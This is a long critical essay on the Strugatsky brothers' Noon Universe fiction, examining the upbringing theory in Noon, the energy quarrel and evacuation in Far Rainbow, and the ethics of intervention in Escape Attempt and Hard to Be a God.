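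This was not very exotic in the Soviet Union, where Khrushchev's government was opening boarding schools in the 1950s. Its reformers expected communist society to begin in these schools, and thought the task of creating it was too hard for parents. The brothers also had painful memories of separation. During the siege of Leningrad, their mother had to put Boris in an orphanage because she could not get to work with him. The literary scholar E. A. Velikanova says that the brothers proclaim a "forced necessity of orphanhood" in their theory, though parents are still present in *Noon*. One of the boys gets careers advice from his father, who is home on leave from a factory in space.

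Ant Skalandis, the brothers' biographer, describes the theory as a planetary system in which first-class professionals raise children outside the family, and as "the only correct path" to a happy future. His summary is weaker evidence than a statement by either brother would be. Boris kept returning to the theory in an online interview that ran from 1998 to 2012, but Skalandis also says that the brothers only ever named it, and that it did not advance at all between 1948 and 1984. They never settled when this upbringing should begin. Arkady's letters gave the age of five, and half a century later Boris told his readers that children left their parents at one.

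### The plot in room 18

The chapter "The Conspirators" comes closest to showing the theory at work. Four boys of about fourteen, led by Gennady Komov, known as the Captain, share room 18 at a boarding school in Anyudin. Nobody will let them be spacemen for another ten years, so they have spent forty days secretly studying machines that make breathable air. Their written plan has three points, the last of which is to see what happens. They mean to climb out of the window before dawn, stow away on a ship and help settle Venus.

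The boys' teacher, Tenin, comes into their room while they are in the shower. He notices that the photograph of Gorbovsky is missing from above the Captain's bed, looks under the beds and in the cupboard, and finds a packed rucksack and a ladder made of sheets. He could forbid the expedition. He could even do nothing, because nobody will let the boys past Anyudin, but then the whole school would laugh at them when they returned. Tenin wants them to see for themselves that they must not go, without humiliating them or forcing them to lie to him.

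He needs about five hours for this. He tells the boys he has heard that Walter Saronyan, their former roommate, has been bullying someone, and that the story needs careful checking. He knows that this is wrong and that a colleague will have every right to complain. The boys find Walter at a pond and accuse him of hitting a much smaller child. They decide not to beat him up, partly because it would leave bruises. Instead, Pol swims across with Walter's clothes and leaves them among the nettles on the far bank. The boys also lecture Walter about lying to his teacher, which the Captain finds hard to bear because he is lying to his own teacher.

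Tenin uses the time to learn the six-hundred-page Venus project by heart and absorb four books on artificial atmospheres, using a machine that gives him a splitting headache. In the evening he gets the boys excited about will-o'-the-wisps, which science has still not explained, and only then remarks that one of the Captain's technical drawings is badly done. The Captain rushes to defend it. By midnight the boys realize they know almost nothing about the subject, and they give up Venus for the marshes. Tenin sits outside in his aircraft, looking up at their window and reflecting that one always turns out to be right in the end, even if one isn't always sure of it.

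The story is affectionate and slightly alarming. Tenin knows a handful of children extremely well, gives hardly any orders and works harder than they do, and it is easy to believe this would produce decent adults. He also gets his way by hiding what he knows and using another boy as bait. He is a benevolent guardian on a small scale, meaning someone far more capable who acts for others' good by his own judgement, with or without their consent. The agents Earth later sends to other planets work in much the same way, but they mostly steer adults.

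In Tenin's defence, his pupils are children, and they forgive him. Years later Pol is delighted to tell one of his old room-mates that their teacher deliberately set them on Walter. The others had all worked this out already, but nobody asks Walter what he thinks about it.

The method also requires a great many teachers. Room 18 seems to have a teacher to itself for four pupils, and room 20 has one for five. If a tenth of Earth's ten billion people were pupils at such schools, they would need between 200 and 250 million teachers, each able to master a planetary engineering project in an evening. *Strugatsky's high theory of upbringing* notes that the brothers did not explain where all these teachers would come from. The first generation is especially hard to explain, because the founders of the schools cannot have attended them.

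### Remaking people or remaking institutions

Сергеев treats Efremov's utopias as attempts to rebuild society and the Strugatskys' as attempts to remake the human being. He argues that the first aim dropped off the agenda in the late 1960s, when hopes of reform had faded and the authorities had clamped down, while the second occupied science fiction writers well into the 1980s. Editors in those years discouraged the brothers from calling the Noon world communist, which Boris said suited them quite well.

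In *Noon*, though, society already depends mostly on people having been remade. Nothing visible restrains the World Council, and Earth is safe from it only because of the kind of people who sit on it. Efremov, more cautious, expected upbringing to fail now and then and kept courts, exile and the Island of Oblivion in reserve. The Strugatskys expected more from their schools and provided almost nothing to fall back on, so it is perhaps unsurprising that their Earth later acquires a secret service.

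It is also unclear where the remaking of people should stop. Sheila tells Slavin that her generation dreams of an all-powerful human who will cancel any law of nature he dislikes. She admits they don't properly understand the dream.

### The good and the better

The brothers said that the conflicts in their early books were "between the good and the better". Suvin, in *On the Strugatsky Brothers*, takes this to mean that everyone accepts the same ethics and that, apart from a few remnants of selfishness, the only fundamental struggle left is with nature. He sees doubt in some of the later stories, including "The Meeting", in which Pol regrets having killed an alien creature that may have been intelligent. Ezra Glinter repeats the brothers' phrase in *(Give Me That) Old-Time Socialist Utopia* (The Paris Review, 2015) and defends *Noon* against the charge of propaganda. He reads it as a set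 of compassionate stories about people seeking scientific and personal fulfilment, and as a reminder of why the Soviet promise attracted people.

Glinter is right about the tone, and the formula fits the argument over Venus very well, but it doesn't fit the small boy whom Walter hits. Two good people with incompatible plans for a planet also still need a procedure for choosing between them, and neither will hold back out of guilt.

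The formula also assumes shared values, and in *Noon* people share values largely because their schools taught them the same ones. The obvious objection is that people never chose these values. If experts design a child's character, the adult's later approval of the result is part of the design and cannot show that the design was good. The same doubt applies to Pol's delight at Tenin's trick.

Arkady's letters of 1948 contain part of an answer. Nobody chooses their upbringing, and parents also shape their children's values, though haphazardly. But their influence differs from one family to the next, and people with different upbringings can notice each other's mistakes. A single system for the whole planet loses some of that protection, even if its teachers are as individual as Tenin.

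Boris's formula, in which the teacher finds and develops the child's main talent, is less neutral than it sounds. The brothers themselves joked that under communism a few poor fellows would turn out to have a genius for torture or executions. Somebody has to decide which talents to leave undeveloped, and that decision requires a view of what people should be like.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Slavin and Kondratyev. Neither went through the schools, so the schools cannot have produced their approval, and both come to like the new Earth, Slavin within weeks. They are imperfect judges, because the brothers invented them. They also set out from a country that had apparently renamed itself the Union of Soviet Communist Republics, so they needed little persuading. And they arrived as grown men, whom Earth gave more freedom than it gives children. When Kondratyev told his friends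 that he didn't want to be looked after, they let him walk off into the city by himself, whereas the school in Anyudin uses silent rays to put boys to sleep if they are still throwing pillows late at night.

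## Scarcity and disaster on a scientists' planet: Far Rainbow

The kitchen machine in *Noon* is easy to give away, because the factory can make another and nobody needs two. *Far Rainbow* (1963) takes place on a planet where nearly everyone wants more than there is. Rainbow is a hot, almost empty world, and most of its settlers are physicists. They are trying to send objects instantly across space, which they call zero-transport, and the work takes enormous amounts of energy. When the novel opens, they are already quarrelling over electricity. About a day later, a wave of destruction is closing in on their only city, and there is not enough room for everyone on the one ship available.

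### A quarrel over electricity

Leonid Gorbovsky, the captain who helps find Kondratyev a job in *Noon*, has just brought Rainbow a hundred ulmotrons, research equipment that the planet cannot make itself. He visits his old friend Matvei Vyazanitsyn, the planet's director, who thanks him and says he needs six hundred.

The energy shortage is worse. The physicists used two million megawatt-hours last year. This year they have already used fifteen million and applied for sixty million more. Fifteen million is roughly what a small European country uses in a year.

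The scientists have also split into two camps. Etienne Lamondois and his followers want to perfect zero-transport, while a man called Aristotle and his followers would rather study the Wave, its destructive side effect. A year earlier the two men were walking arm in arm. Two days before Gorbovsky's visit, Matvei had to separate them in his office while their supporters shouted under the windows. Lamondois's people had seized the whole energy reserve, and Aristotle's people wanted to beat them up for it. According to Matvei, one side steals power and the other tries to recruit tourists who only came for a rest.

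Others bluff. A woman calls to complain that the physicists won't lower a radiation barrier on a mountain, and that someone named Rodrigos has told her the director has no right to interfere. Matvei knows Rodrigos is only a mechanic. He calls someone else at the site and learns the barrier is already down.

Matvei seems to govern mostly by knowing everybody and shouting at them. Rainbow has its own Council, as Earth has the World Council, but he says it now only handles disputes. He has sent for a book on Roman law, has caught himself calling Lamondois the defendant and Aristotle the plaintiff, and threatens to bring in police and juries. He is mostly joking, but theft and brawling have come back, and dealing with them is a large part of why other societies keep police.

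Matvei and Kaneko, the energy planner, have also asked a computer for the optimal strategy and got nothing useful. A computer could divide up the energy if it were first told how much zero-transport is worth compared with research on the Wave, but the two camps cannot agree on that. While Matvei is still complaining, Kaneko walks in with thorns in his carefully combed hair and resigns, saying he can no longer work with people.

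In *Noon*, embarrassment keeps people's orders modest. The physicists on Rainbow aren't embarrassed to take all the energy, because they want it for science. The Strugatskys had counted on the hunger for knowledge to keep communism from stagnating, and on Rainbow that hunger has grown more than sevenfold in a year.

Swarthmore College's course page *Far Rainbow* describes the novel as being about how progress interacts with human foibles, "from petty theft of electric power to grandiose experimental hubris". This is a fair summary, but "petty" understates the theft. The thieves steal because they are devoted to their work, as the utopia's schools taught them to be. That is a bigger problem for the utopia than ordinary greed, which the schools are supposed to cure.

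Matvei complains that the physicists refuse to learn the words "not allowed", which the children on the planet understand well. Gorbovsky's navigator, Mark Walkenstein, says that his own generation didn't know those words either. Matvei replies that Mark's generation was lucky, because physics was in a crisis when they were young and nobody needed more than they were given. If he is right, some of the good behaviour in *Noon* may be due less to upbringing than to nobody wanting anything that required a lot of resources.

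### A fountain that was too small

When the physicists use zero-transport to move even a small platinum cube at the equator, fountains of degenerate matter burst out at the poles as a side effect. They bring the Wave, which is black and deadly to all living things. Observation posts are there to detect it, and semi-automatic machines called charybdises are there to stop it.

On the night before Gorbovsky's visit, Robert Sklyarov is on duty at one of these posts. He is a strong, handsome young man who thinks he is the stupidest physicist on the planet. A worried colleague, Patrick, calls him. The institute has just sent off twenty kilograms and expected a powerful Wave, but its instruments show only a thin fountain. Robert would expect a fountain that size from a hundred grams, or perhaps a hundred and fifty.

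That is out by a factor of more than a hundred. Patrick's formula is accurate only to within a factor of about ten, which is not enough to explain the difference. Robert has worked out a better formula and drawn a coloured frame around it. He is reaching for a pencil to show it off when Patrick drifts away from the screen, muttering that he will have to look into this properly. Another physicist apologises and ends the call so that they can all go to bed.

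With hindsight this looks like the first sign of the catastrophe, and three competent people fail to follow it up. Patrick never gets enough sleep, and Robert is too afraid of looking silly to press the point. None of them is hiding anything or brushing aside a known danger, as Bet Lon did in *Andromeda*.

By morning Robert has a visitor, who tells him to leave the post at once and fly south. Robert refuses to abandon the ulmotrons, a natural reaction on a planet that has a hundred new ones and needs six hundred, and his refusal nearly kills him. The wind ahead of the Wave hits the post, and falling machinery crushes the visitor. Robert flees in terror.

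### Kamill

The visitor is Kamill, the last survivor of the Baker's Dozen, a group of thirteen scientists who joined themselves to machines. He wears a white plastic helmet that covers his forehead and ears, and his round eyes do not blink. He turns up without warning, answers questions strictly in the order people ask them, and doesn't seem to feel the heat. Tanya Turchina, Robert's girlfriend, tests him by asking him to multiply 685 by a number in the millions. He answers "a lot", somewhere near three billion. The correct figure is about 2.6 billion, and Tanya remarks that he isn't very accurate. Kamill gives something like a smile, which Robert finds sinister.

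Nobody likes Kamill. He sometimes comes to the Council and says things its members can't follow, and when they do follow him, they have no answer. Lamondois says Kamill makes him feel like a foolish grandson with a clever grandfather. Kamill tells Robert that science is a labyrinth in which Robert and his colleagues see only the walls and measure their success by the distance from the start. It would be different, he says, if they had seen it from above. Robert asks whether Kamill has, but Kamill doesn't answer.

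Kamill seems to suspect early what is coming. At the post, before anyone else is alarmed, he mentions that he and Robert will soon have to part, and blames science. Over breakfast he asks whether the *Arrow*, apparently a ship, has already left. Robert says it left the day before yesterday. "Bad," says Kamill, and adds that he doesn't need the *Arrow* himself.

He could have been much clearer. After coming back from the dead at the wrecked post, he plainly warns the nearest settlement by videophone that a second Wave of a new kind is following the first. He says that nothing will stop it and that the Council must start evacuating the planet. Then the Wave reaches the post and he dies again.

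Kamill is probably the best-informed person on Rainbow, but he has very little influence on what happens. Robert argues with him about equipment, and the physicists still send the charybdises against the Wave. Later, Gorbovsky, not Kamill, has to decide who will live. People on Rainbow respect Kamill's intelligence, but they don't trust him with anything that matters to them, and he has made no effort to earn their trust. Robert thinks arguing with him about morals is useless because Kamill wouldn't understand the subject.

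(The article *Arkady and Boris Strugatsky* on Kris Yotam's wiki dates from this novel the brothers' belief that humanity would split into unequal groups, the subject of their last Noon book. Kamill may be an early hint of it, though one survivor doesn't make much of a group.)

### Places on the ship

The Wave destroys the charybdises, including one that Robert drives by hand to give his friends time to escape. The whole population is ordered to gather in the Capital, and the physicists obey, though that morning they had refused to accept being told that something was "not allowed". Waves are now approaching from north and south. People make desperate plans to dig a huge cave under the city, to jump over the Wave, or to dive beneath it in the southern ocean.

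The only ship is Gorbovsky's *Tariel II*, which is there because of the ulmotrons. It cannot hold everyone, and no other ship will arrive in time. Gorbovsky announces that it will take the children.

Gorbovsky is an unelected visitor to a planet with its own director and Council. His only formal authority seems to be a captain's right to decide who comes aboard, and he could not enforce it if a few dozen frightened adults rushed the ship. His decision holds because everyone in the Capital agrees with it.

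The crowd has already accepted Gorbovsky's decision to save the children when, at the last moment, he refuses to board, leaving more room for others and putting his first mate in command. His self-sacrifice therefore doesn't explain why they accepted it. They accepted the rule itself, which is a good one for a crisis because anyone can see who is a child. Nobody has to compare Lamondois with Aristotle, or a surgeon with a cook, and no adult can gain by arguing.

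So the settlers share out places on the ship far more easily than electricity, even though those left behind will die. They can do this because they already agree that children come first, not because they have become better people since the morning. They have never agreed whether zero-transport matters more than the Wave. Their agreement about the ship is encouraging about communist Earth only up to a point, because most of what a government has to ration is more like electricity, where people disagree about priorities.

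A strict calculation might have justified a few places for leading physicists, who carry years of work in their heads and could explain what went wrong if anyone repeated the experiment elsewhere. Under Gorbovsky's rule they get none, and they don't protest. Afterwards a crowd of scientists comes to him to plead for their work, as they did over the energy, but now they ask only that he take their papers, which they think too valuable to send up in small rockets. The crew strip out parts of the ship's machinery, and some of the documents go aboard with the children.

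It probably also helps that people on Rainbow don't think of children as belonging to particular parents. The children live together in a Children's Village, where Tanya is one of the teachers. That morning Walkenstein remarked that a child needs a good teacher, not a good father. Most of the ship's passengers are about to become orphans, but Earth already brings up its children in boarding schools, so their parents at least know who will look after them.

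### Robert's choice

One man, Robert, does break the rule. On his way from the abandoned Children's Village, he finds Tanya and some of the children on the steppe with an aerobus that has run out of fuel. His flyer carries only two people. He takes Tanya, more or less by force, and leaves the children to die, knowing that she will hate him for it.

He has just risked his life in the charybdis, and he is ashamed of nearly everything he does, but he is in love and nobody is there to stop him. In the Capital he tries again, arguing with Gorbovsky that Tanya should go up with the children, but she refuses outright.

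Robert's episode on the steppe is the most uncomfortable in the book, and the best evidence about coordination without coercion. In the Capital, anyone who pushed forward would do it in front of colleagues and friends. On the steppe, Robert has the only working vehicle and no witnesses whose opinion he puts above Tanya's life. The utopia's safeguards fail completely there but hold in the Capital, though in Tanya's case partly because she would rather die than take a place. The novel doesn't show what would have happened if she had said yes, or if fifty people had each pleaded for someone they loved.

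*Far Rainbow* also does not show how such a society would deal with Robert afterwards. Tanya forgives him as they sit on the beach with Gorbovsky and Kamill, waiting for the end. Nearby, some young men who had volunteered to test zero-transport on themselves swim out towards the southern Wave with a blind friend, who is playing the banjo. Kamill has already died twice and come back, so he presumably cannot count on dying with the others.

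Later books mention Gorbovsky as alive and well. Readers have supposed that the two Waves must have cancelled each other out, but the brothers admitted that they had forgotten about him. It seems fairer to ignore the later books when judging what people do in this novel, because the people on the beach believe they are about to die, and the brothers also thought they would.

The community is also small. Tanya jokes about a population density of one person per million square kilometres, which would be about five hundred people on a planet the size of Earth. Small groups who know one another can often share things without police. Earth's ten billion people, most of whom will never meet, have to share for the rest of their lives rather than for one afternoon.

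### Who agreed to the risk

The physicists made this Wave themselves. They had known for years that their experiments released something deadly at both poles, and they kept making the experiments bigger. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Strugatski, Arkady and Boris* says that in the novel history, "with its pain", invades human existence through a physical catastrophe. Utopian hope does look much shakier here than in *Noon*, but "invades" suggests that the catastrophe came from outside.

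The physicists and the young volunteers had chosen that risk, but the tourists hadn't, nor had the two girls of about ten who rang the director that morning to invite him to their summer party. Nobody seems to have asked whether a planet with a Children's Village was the right place for this research, or whether the *Tariel II* should have stayed in orbit during the experiments. Matvei couldn't even stop people from stealing electricity. A Council that could make people accept a refusal might have kept the experiments small until there were enough ships to evacuate everyone.

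## The first interventions: Escape Attempt and Hard to Be a God

The physicists on Rainbow endangered only their own settlement. In *Escape Attempt* (1962) and *Hard to Be a God* (1964), people from the same Earth land among strangers who are already making one another suffer, and must decide what they may do about it. The heroes of the first book have never considered the question, but those of the second do rather worse, even though they have an institute that studies it.

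### The camp on Saula

Anton, a pilot, and his friend Vadim are leaving for a hunting holiday on the planet Pandora when a stranger called Saul Repnin, who says he is a historian, asks them to drop him on an uninhabited planet. They choose an unexplored one, name it Saula after him, and find human beings there.

According to TV Tropes, the first people the travellers find in *Escape Attempt* are several adolescents who have frozen to death. The travellers assume that there has just been a catastrophe and set aside the rule against interfering so that they can help the survivors. Earth forbids anyone to approach a new civilization without permission from the Commission for Contacts, but it is hard to blame them for not waiting when they thought people needed rescuing.

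The dead come from a camp, not a catastrophe. Guards with spears drive the camp's prisoners, dressed in sacking, through the snow. Nearby, machines that the Wanderers left behind roll along a road in an endless column, and the guards make the prisoners poke at them to learn how they work. A guard the travellers capture explains that the prisoners are criminals who wanted strange things. Such treatment is routine in Saula's early feudal society.

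Anton and Vadim, the kind of men the schoolboys in *Noon* grow up to be, understand suffering caused by accidents but not suffering imposed by guards. They offer the prisoners food and goodwill, but neither changes anything, because it is the guards, not bad luck, who keep the prisoners cold and hungry. The guards have spears and will take whatever a visitor gives the prisoners as soon as the visitor leaves.

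Saul understands the place at once. He tells the younger men that they want to change the natural course of history, that history is humanity itself, and that nobody can break the back of one without breaking the other's. Then he opens fire on the column of machines himself. The machines keep coming, and the three of them go home.

The events on Saula are thin evidence about intervention in general, because the visitors are two holidaymakers with no plan, no training and hardly any knowledge of the country. Their failure to abolish slavery during a short visit doesn't show whether a prepared expedition would fail too.

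### The deserter

Back on Earth, Saul disappears and leaves a note. He is a Soviet prisoner of war, not a historian. He broke out of a Nazi concentration camp with a guard's gun. With one clip of ammunition left, he lost heart and fled into the twenty-second century. The brothers don't explain how he did this. In their drafts, he had escaped from a Soviet camp. In the note he calls himself a deserter and says that he is ashamed and is going back. He dies in a gunfight soon after he arrives.

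One clip of ammunition will not affect the outcome of the war, and Saul doesn't claim that it will. He had run away to a time when the camps were history, but he found a camp on the first planet he visited and could do nothing useful there. In his own century he has a gun, knows the guards and is one of the people they are trying to kill, so his right to interfere is not in question.

Saul's note tells Anton and Vadim to return to Saula and do their work while he finishes his, so he doesn't believe that people should fight evil only at home. He thinks they have a duty there, although he has just watched them fail at it. He has also warned them about breaking history's back, and he doesn't say how they could do their duty without breaking it. In *Hard to Be a God*, the people who face that problem are professionals.

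### An observer with a sword

The hero of Hard to Be a God is another Anton, a young historian. The Institute of Experimental History has placed him and his colleagues undercover on a planet that resembles medieval Earth, with elements of both Europe and Japan. In the city of Arkanar he passes for a nobleman, Don Rumata of Estor. His childhood friend Pashka works in a neighbouring state as Don Gug, and their superior, Alexander Vasilyevich, goes by Don Kondor.

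Summaries of the novel disagree about what these men are there to do. In EBSCO's *Hard to Be a God by Boris Strugatsky*, their task is to guide the planet towards a socialist future. In the blurb of Penguin Random House's *Es ist schwer, ein Gott zu sein*, they record events for Earth, and their supreme rule is to stay neutral and never intervene. Albanese (2023), in *È difficile essere un dio*, combines the two accounts, writing that the historians must observe without interfering directly while trying to hurry the locals towards communism. She quotes the Institute's aims from the novel, which are to teach, unite and guide these people and save them from themselves, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without interfering.

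In practice the Institute tolerates some interference but forbids bloodshed. In one of the novel's epigraphs, from Ernest Hemingway, an agent is told that he must carry a weapon for the sake of authority but may not use it under any circumstances. Rumata wears two swords and has a great deal of gold, which he spends on hiding doctors, teachers and poets and getting them across the border. He also pays bandits such as Vaga the Wheel to help. Šindelář reckons that for every life the observers save, dozens or even hundreds are lost.

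Rumata could call in helicopters and modern weapons, and has done so once already, but he lacks permission to intervene. For much of the book he thinks his superiors may be right to refuse it. Albanese, following Suvin, describes the historians as morally obliged to intervene but lacking the power to do so, though "permission" would be more accurate than "power".

### Basis theory

Apart from their horror of killing, they refuse because of basis theory, the fictional science of history that Earth's observers use to predict how a feudal society must develop. In the version that scholars in the Noon Universe accept, as Šindelář outlines it, every human society passes through the same stages, from primitive communities to slavery, feudalism and capitalism, and ends in the apparently inevitable victory of communism. He compares this to the ideas of the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who promised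 laws of society as certain as the law of a falling stone, laws that people on the Strugatskys' Earth believe they have found.

Anyone who accepts the theory has good reason to be patient. Don Kondor tells Rumata that neither of them will live to see any tangible result of their work. He says that historians count in centuries, not in seconds as physicists do, and that the two of them are only preparing the soil, not yet sowing. If a feudal kingdom is going to improve anyway, an agent who kills a tyrant gains a few decades at most and may do unforeseeable damage.

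Don Reba, the first minister of Arkanar, does not fit, because his Grey storm troopers are hunting down everyone who can read. *Representation of History in the Brothers Strugatsky's Novel* (Gerhard, 2018) quotes a speech in which one of the Greys wants to hang people for knowing their multiplication tables. The more systematic Father Kin, a sadist turned monk, runs the Patriotic School and has written a treatise on informing. He explains that the state needs loyal people, not clever ones, and that its rules will be blind faith in the laws, unconditional obedience to them, and constant surveillance of everybody by everybody.

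Reba is getting rid of doctors, including those his own side will need. Rumata thinks only a modern kind of politics can explain this, since a feudal king might hang a poet who annoyed him but would not get rid of people he needed. He tells Don Kondor that the situation in Arkanar lies outside basis theory, that some new systematic factor is at work, and that these are "typical fascist practices". Kondor appeals to duty and the longer view. As many sensible superiors would, he trusts a theory covering thousands of years of history over his young colleague's very strong impression of one city.

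Rumata is soon proved right, partly through his own efforts. He has been looking for Doctor Budakh, a famous physician whom Reba seems to have kidnapped, and he gets the sick king to demand that Budakh treat him. Reba produces a false Budakh, who poisons the king. According to the article *Hard to Be a God* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Reba then has the doctor executed, and because the crown prince has died while Rumata was guarding him, Reba can blame the whole coup on Rumata. Reba encourages bandits to loot the city, then calls in the army of the Holy Order, which slaughters the bandits and the guardsmen and makes Arkanar a province of the Order.

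Rumata has killed nobody, but his attempt to rescue a doctor gave Reba a way to the king's bedside. An agent whose advice a king listens to can change a country's history by recommending a physician, yet the Institute's rule against killing assumes that bloodshed does the damage.

### Advice to a god

Rumata makes a pact of non-aggression with Reba and uses it to get the real Budakh out of the Merry Tower, where the torturers work. Over a meal, Budakh admires the human ability to get used to anything, which he considers a gift from God. Exasperated, Rumata asks why the only people with any real knowledge let others despise them, lock them up and burn them, and why they keep the search for knowledge apart from the struggle against evil. The answer doesn't satisfy him, so he asks instead what Budakh would advise God to do, if he had the chance, to make the world good.

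Budakh thinks this is a game. He doesn't know that Rumata comes from Earth, which could do most of what Budakh is about to suggest.

Budach first proposes that God give people all the bread, meat and wine they want, along with clothes and shelter, so that hunger and everything that divides people will disappear. Rumata, answering for God, says the strong will take these gifts from the weak, who will be as poor as before. Anton and Vadim learn the same thing in Escape Attempt.

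Budakh then suggests that God bring the cruel rulers to their senses. Rumata answers that their cruelty makes them strong, and that if they lose it, they will lose their power and other cruel men will take their place.

Budakh stops smiling and proposes that God should punish the cruel, to discourage the rest. Rumata replies that people are born weak and become strong when there is nobody stronger around. If God removes the cruel men at the top, the strongest of those below will replace them and become cruel too. God would eventually have to punish everyone.

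Budakh next suggests giving people so much that nobody needs to take anything from anybody else. Rumata replies that people who receive everything from God's hands without working for it will forget how to work and lose their taste for life. They will become his domestic animals, and he will have to feed and clothe them for ever. This objection is odd because Rumata's own dinner on Earth comes out of a hatch in the wall. He would presumably say that people on Earth built the hatch themselves, and that the harm lies in depending on somebody else. That is a fair distinction, although most people on Earth had no part in building the hatch.

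Budakh suggests giving the gifts little by little. Rumata replies that people will take everything they need little by little without help. This is his weakest reply, because it assumes that Arkanar will make steady progress if left to itself, even though the Holy Order has just taken the city.

Budakh's last suggestion is that God make people love work and knowledge more than anything else, so that these become the whole meaning of their lives. Rumata recalls that Earth's historians have considered trying this too, by putting hypnotic transmitters on three satellites above the equator and "remoralising" the entire population at once. He admits aloud that he could do it, but asks whether it is worth taking away humanity's history, and whether replacing one humanity with another isn't the same as wiping out the first.

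Budakh has just described the people whom the schools in *Noon* produce, and Rumata is one of them. He is willing to enjoy this condition himself but not to impose it on others by radio. Schooling differs mainly in that it is slower and acts on children, who have no settled adult character to erase. A society that changes over generations can also remember what it used to be and argue about it. But Rumata doesn't explain why changing Arkanar's people with transmitters in an afternoon would count as murder if changing them with Earth's boarding schools over a century would count as history.

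After running out of other suggestions, Budakh asks God to destroy mankind and make it again in a more perfect form. He then asks for something better: "leave us be and let us go our own way" (English translation quoted in Theopolis Institute's *Let us Fix the World*, 2021). Rumata answers slowly that his heart is full of pity and he cannot do that.

He doesn't say which of the two requests he is refusing. Albanese thinks he means the first, and that only compassion keeps him from agreeing that mankind would be better destroyed. But he has just heard the second. If he is answering that one, he is admitting that he and his colleagues won't leave, however good the arguments for leaving may be.

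Rumata's replies are stronger arguments against miracles than against help. Each gift Budakh proposes would change only one thing, and each time the rest of the world spoils it. A god who fed people, restrained their rulers and taught their children might do better, though he would also be running the planet. Nothing Rumata says counts against rescuing one old man from a torture chamber. Budakh was at the table to ask that Arkanar be left to go its own way only because Rumata had intervened to save him.

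### Arata asks for lightning

Arata the Hunchback, a professional rebel who has led one uprising after another, does not want the gods to leave. In his youth he founded a Free Republic, which ended in drunken bloodshed because he believed that freedom alone would turn slaves into gods. Rumata once used a helicopter to save him from execution, so Arata has some idea of who Rumata is, and he asks him for lightning, meaning Earth's weapons.

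Rumata refuses to give Arata weapons from Earth because he foresees what would follow. Arata would win, burn the castles, hang the barons and share out the land among his followers. But the land would be of little use to them without serfs to work it, so serfdom would begin again. With luck, Arata would die before he saw his loyal comrades become the new counts and barons. Rumata reflects that this has happened before, both on Earth and on this planet.

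"You shouldn't have come down from the sky," Arata tells Rumata. He complains that Rumata has already harmed him. Arata used to rely on himself and fight every battle as if it were his last. Now he catches himself saving his strength for a later battle that the god will join. He says Rumata should either hand over the lightning, or draw his own swords and lead, or go away and never return. At this point Rumata thinks the words of the title.

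Arata's complaint is harder to answer than his request. Rumata has shown enough power for Arata to build plans around him, and then declined to use it. The Institute's policy of helping a little in secret and withholding the rest raises people's hopes and then disappoints them. An outsider who stayed away would not do this harm, and one who joined the war would at least give them some of the help they hoped for.

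Rumata also cannot simply do as the locals wish, because the two best men he has met there want different things and nobody has asked the peasants. Budakh asks the gods to leave his people alone, while Arata asks them for guns.

Bogumil Jarmulak, the Polish pastor who wrote the Theopolis Institute essay, draws a conservative moral from the two conversations. He argues that Rumata could have defeated Reba, but that the country's main problem was that its people had not yet become a society. He sees no quick remedy for that and thinks those who want to improve the world should start with themselves. Jarmulak is persuasive about Arata's revolution. His advice is less useful to Rumata, who comes from a planet where people have been improving themselves for at least a century and still have not worked out what they owe their neighbours. Even if Arkanar's people were not ready for freedom, one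 could still think that somebody should have stopped Reba.

### What Rumata does

Rumata is in love with a young woman called Kira and means to take her to Earth when his work is over. When troops of the Holy Order attack his house, crossbow bolts hit her in the neck and chest. She dies, and Rumata picks up his swords.

The brothers skip what happens next and return to it in an epilogue on Earth, where Pashka tells his and Anton's friend Anka that one could see which way Anton had gone. Anton had cut his way through the city to the palace and killed Reba. His colleagues used gas to put all of Arkanar to sleep and brought him home, where he is slowly recovering. When he comes towards Anka, the red on his fingers looks like blood but is wild strawberry juice.

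(Albanese reports an ingenious theory of the critic Sergei Pereslegin, that Arata, not Reba, had Kira killed. In that case Arata got at least one of the things he asked for. She herself blames the Holy Order.)

Gerhard approves of what Rumata does. In her view, he can keep the position of a god only by suppressing his pity, and he refuses it when he takes revenge and fights as a human being among his brothers. She quotes the critic Mark Amusin, who calls the breakdown an act of self-will and a rebellion against the laws of history, instructions, dry theories and superiors. This fits how Rumata feels about the persecuted scholars. But her claim that his violence is a refusal of power is hard to accept. He fights men with pikes and crossbows after years of training that none of them could have had, and most of them had nothing to do with Kira's death. The blogger Smus reads the scene more simply,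 and thinks Rumata's rage proves that he was always just a human being with better equipment.

Šindelář considers the Institute as well as Rumata, who is not the first of its employees to take up arms. Each time, this has caused more suffering and improved nothing. The Strugatskys still sympathise with these men. Šindelář takes the point to be that even a thoroughly good person can endure only so much, and that humane principles can become inhumane when the people who draw them up forget this. If so, the ban on killing was also bad planning, because Earth chose people it had raised from childhood to find cruelty unbearable and told them only to watch it, even though it had given them the means to stop it.

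The massacre certainly counts against this way of intervening, but not clearly against intervention in general, because Rumata was taking revenge and had no aim beyond reaching Reba. Nobody in the novel tries the organised war with Earth's weapons that Arata wanted. Rumata predicts that such a war would fail, and he may be right, but he never tests the prediction. The epilogue doesn't settle the question either, since Pashka and Anka talk about Anton and not about what became of Arkanar without Reba.

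The novel doesn't test pure observation either, because Rumata never practises it. He smuggles scholars, bribes bandits and gives medical advice to kings. Historians who only recorded events would have done none of the harm described here, but Budakh would probably have died in the Merry Tower.

The case against the Institute's compromise is much stronger. It let Rumata become attached to people without letting him protect them, and it depended on his bearing this for years. The Institute could have pulled Rumata out when he first told Kondor that the theory had stopped working. It could also have decided then that Reba was an exception and removed him, which might have meant one death. Either decision would have been hard, but both look better than what happened.

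### From musketeers to storm troopers

The brothers had meant to write something much jollier. In February 1962 they were planning *Seventh Heaven*, a swashbuckler in the manner of *The Three Musketeers*. Albanese recounts the plot from Boris's memoir. A young historian from Earth lives on a planet that is about to enter its age of exploration. The local Columbus discovers a marvellous new continent, but savage beasts make it uninhabitable, and the people ask the historian for help. He sends to Earth for troops and tanks, then finds out that the beasts are intelligent. His chief reprimands him.

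Arkady wanted to keep *Hard to Be a God* light, but Boris hesitated because he hoped to say something about the problems of the day. They were still arguing by letter in March 1963, and by then events had strengthened Boris's case.

On 1 December 1962 Khrushchev visited an exhibition of avant-garde art at the Manege in Moscow and lost his temper. The Party began to demand art that everyone could understand, and over the following months the attacks spread from painters to writers, among them Ilya Ehrenburg and the poet Bella Akhmadulina. They reached science fiction on 26 March 1963, when speakers at a meeting of the Moscow writers' union accused some science fiction writers of being insufficiently communist, or even fascist. Arkady felt he was facing "his majesty the vengeful Idiot", as in 1937 and 1949. Nobody lost their membership this time, and the accused managed to publish a few timid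 replies.

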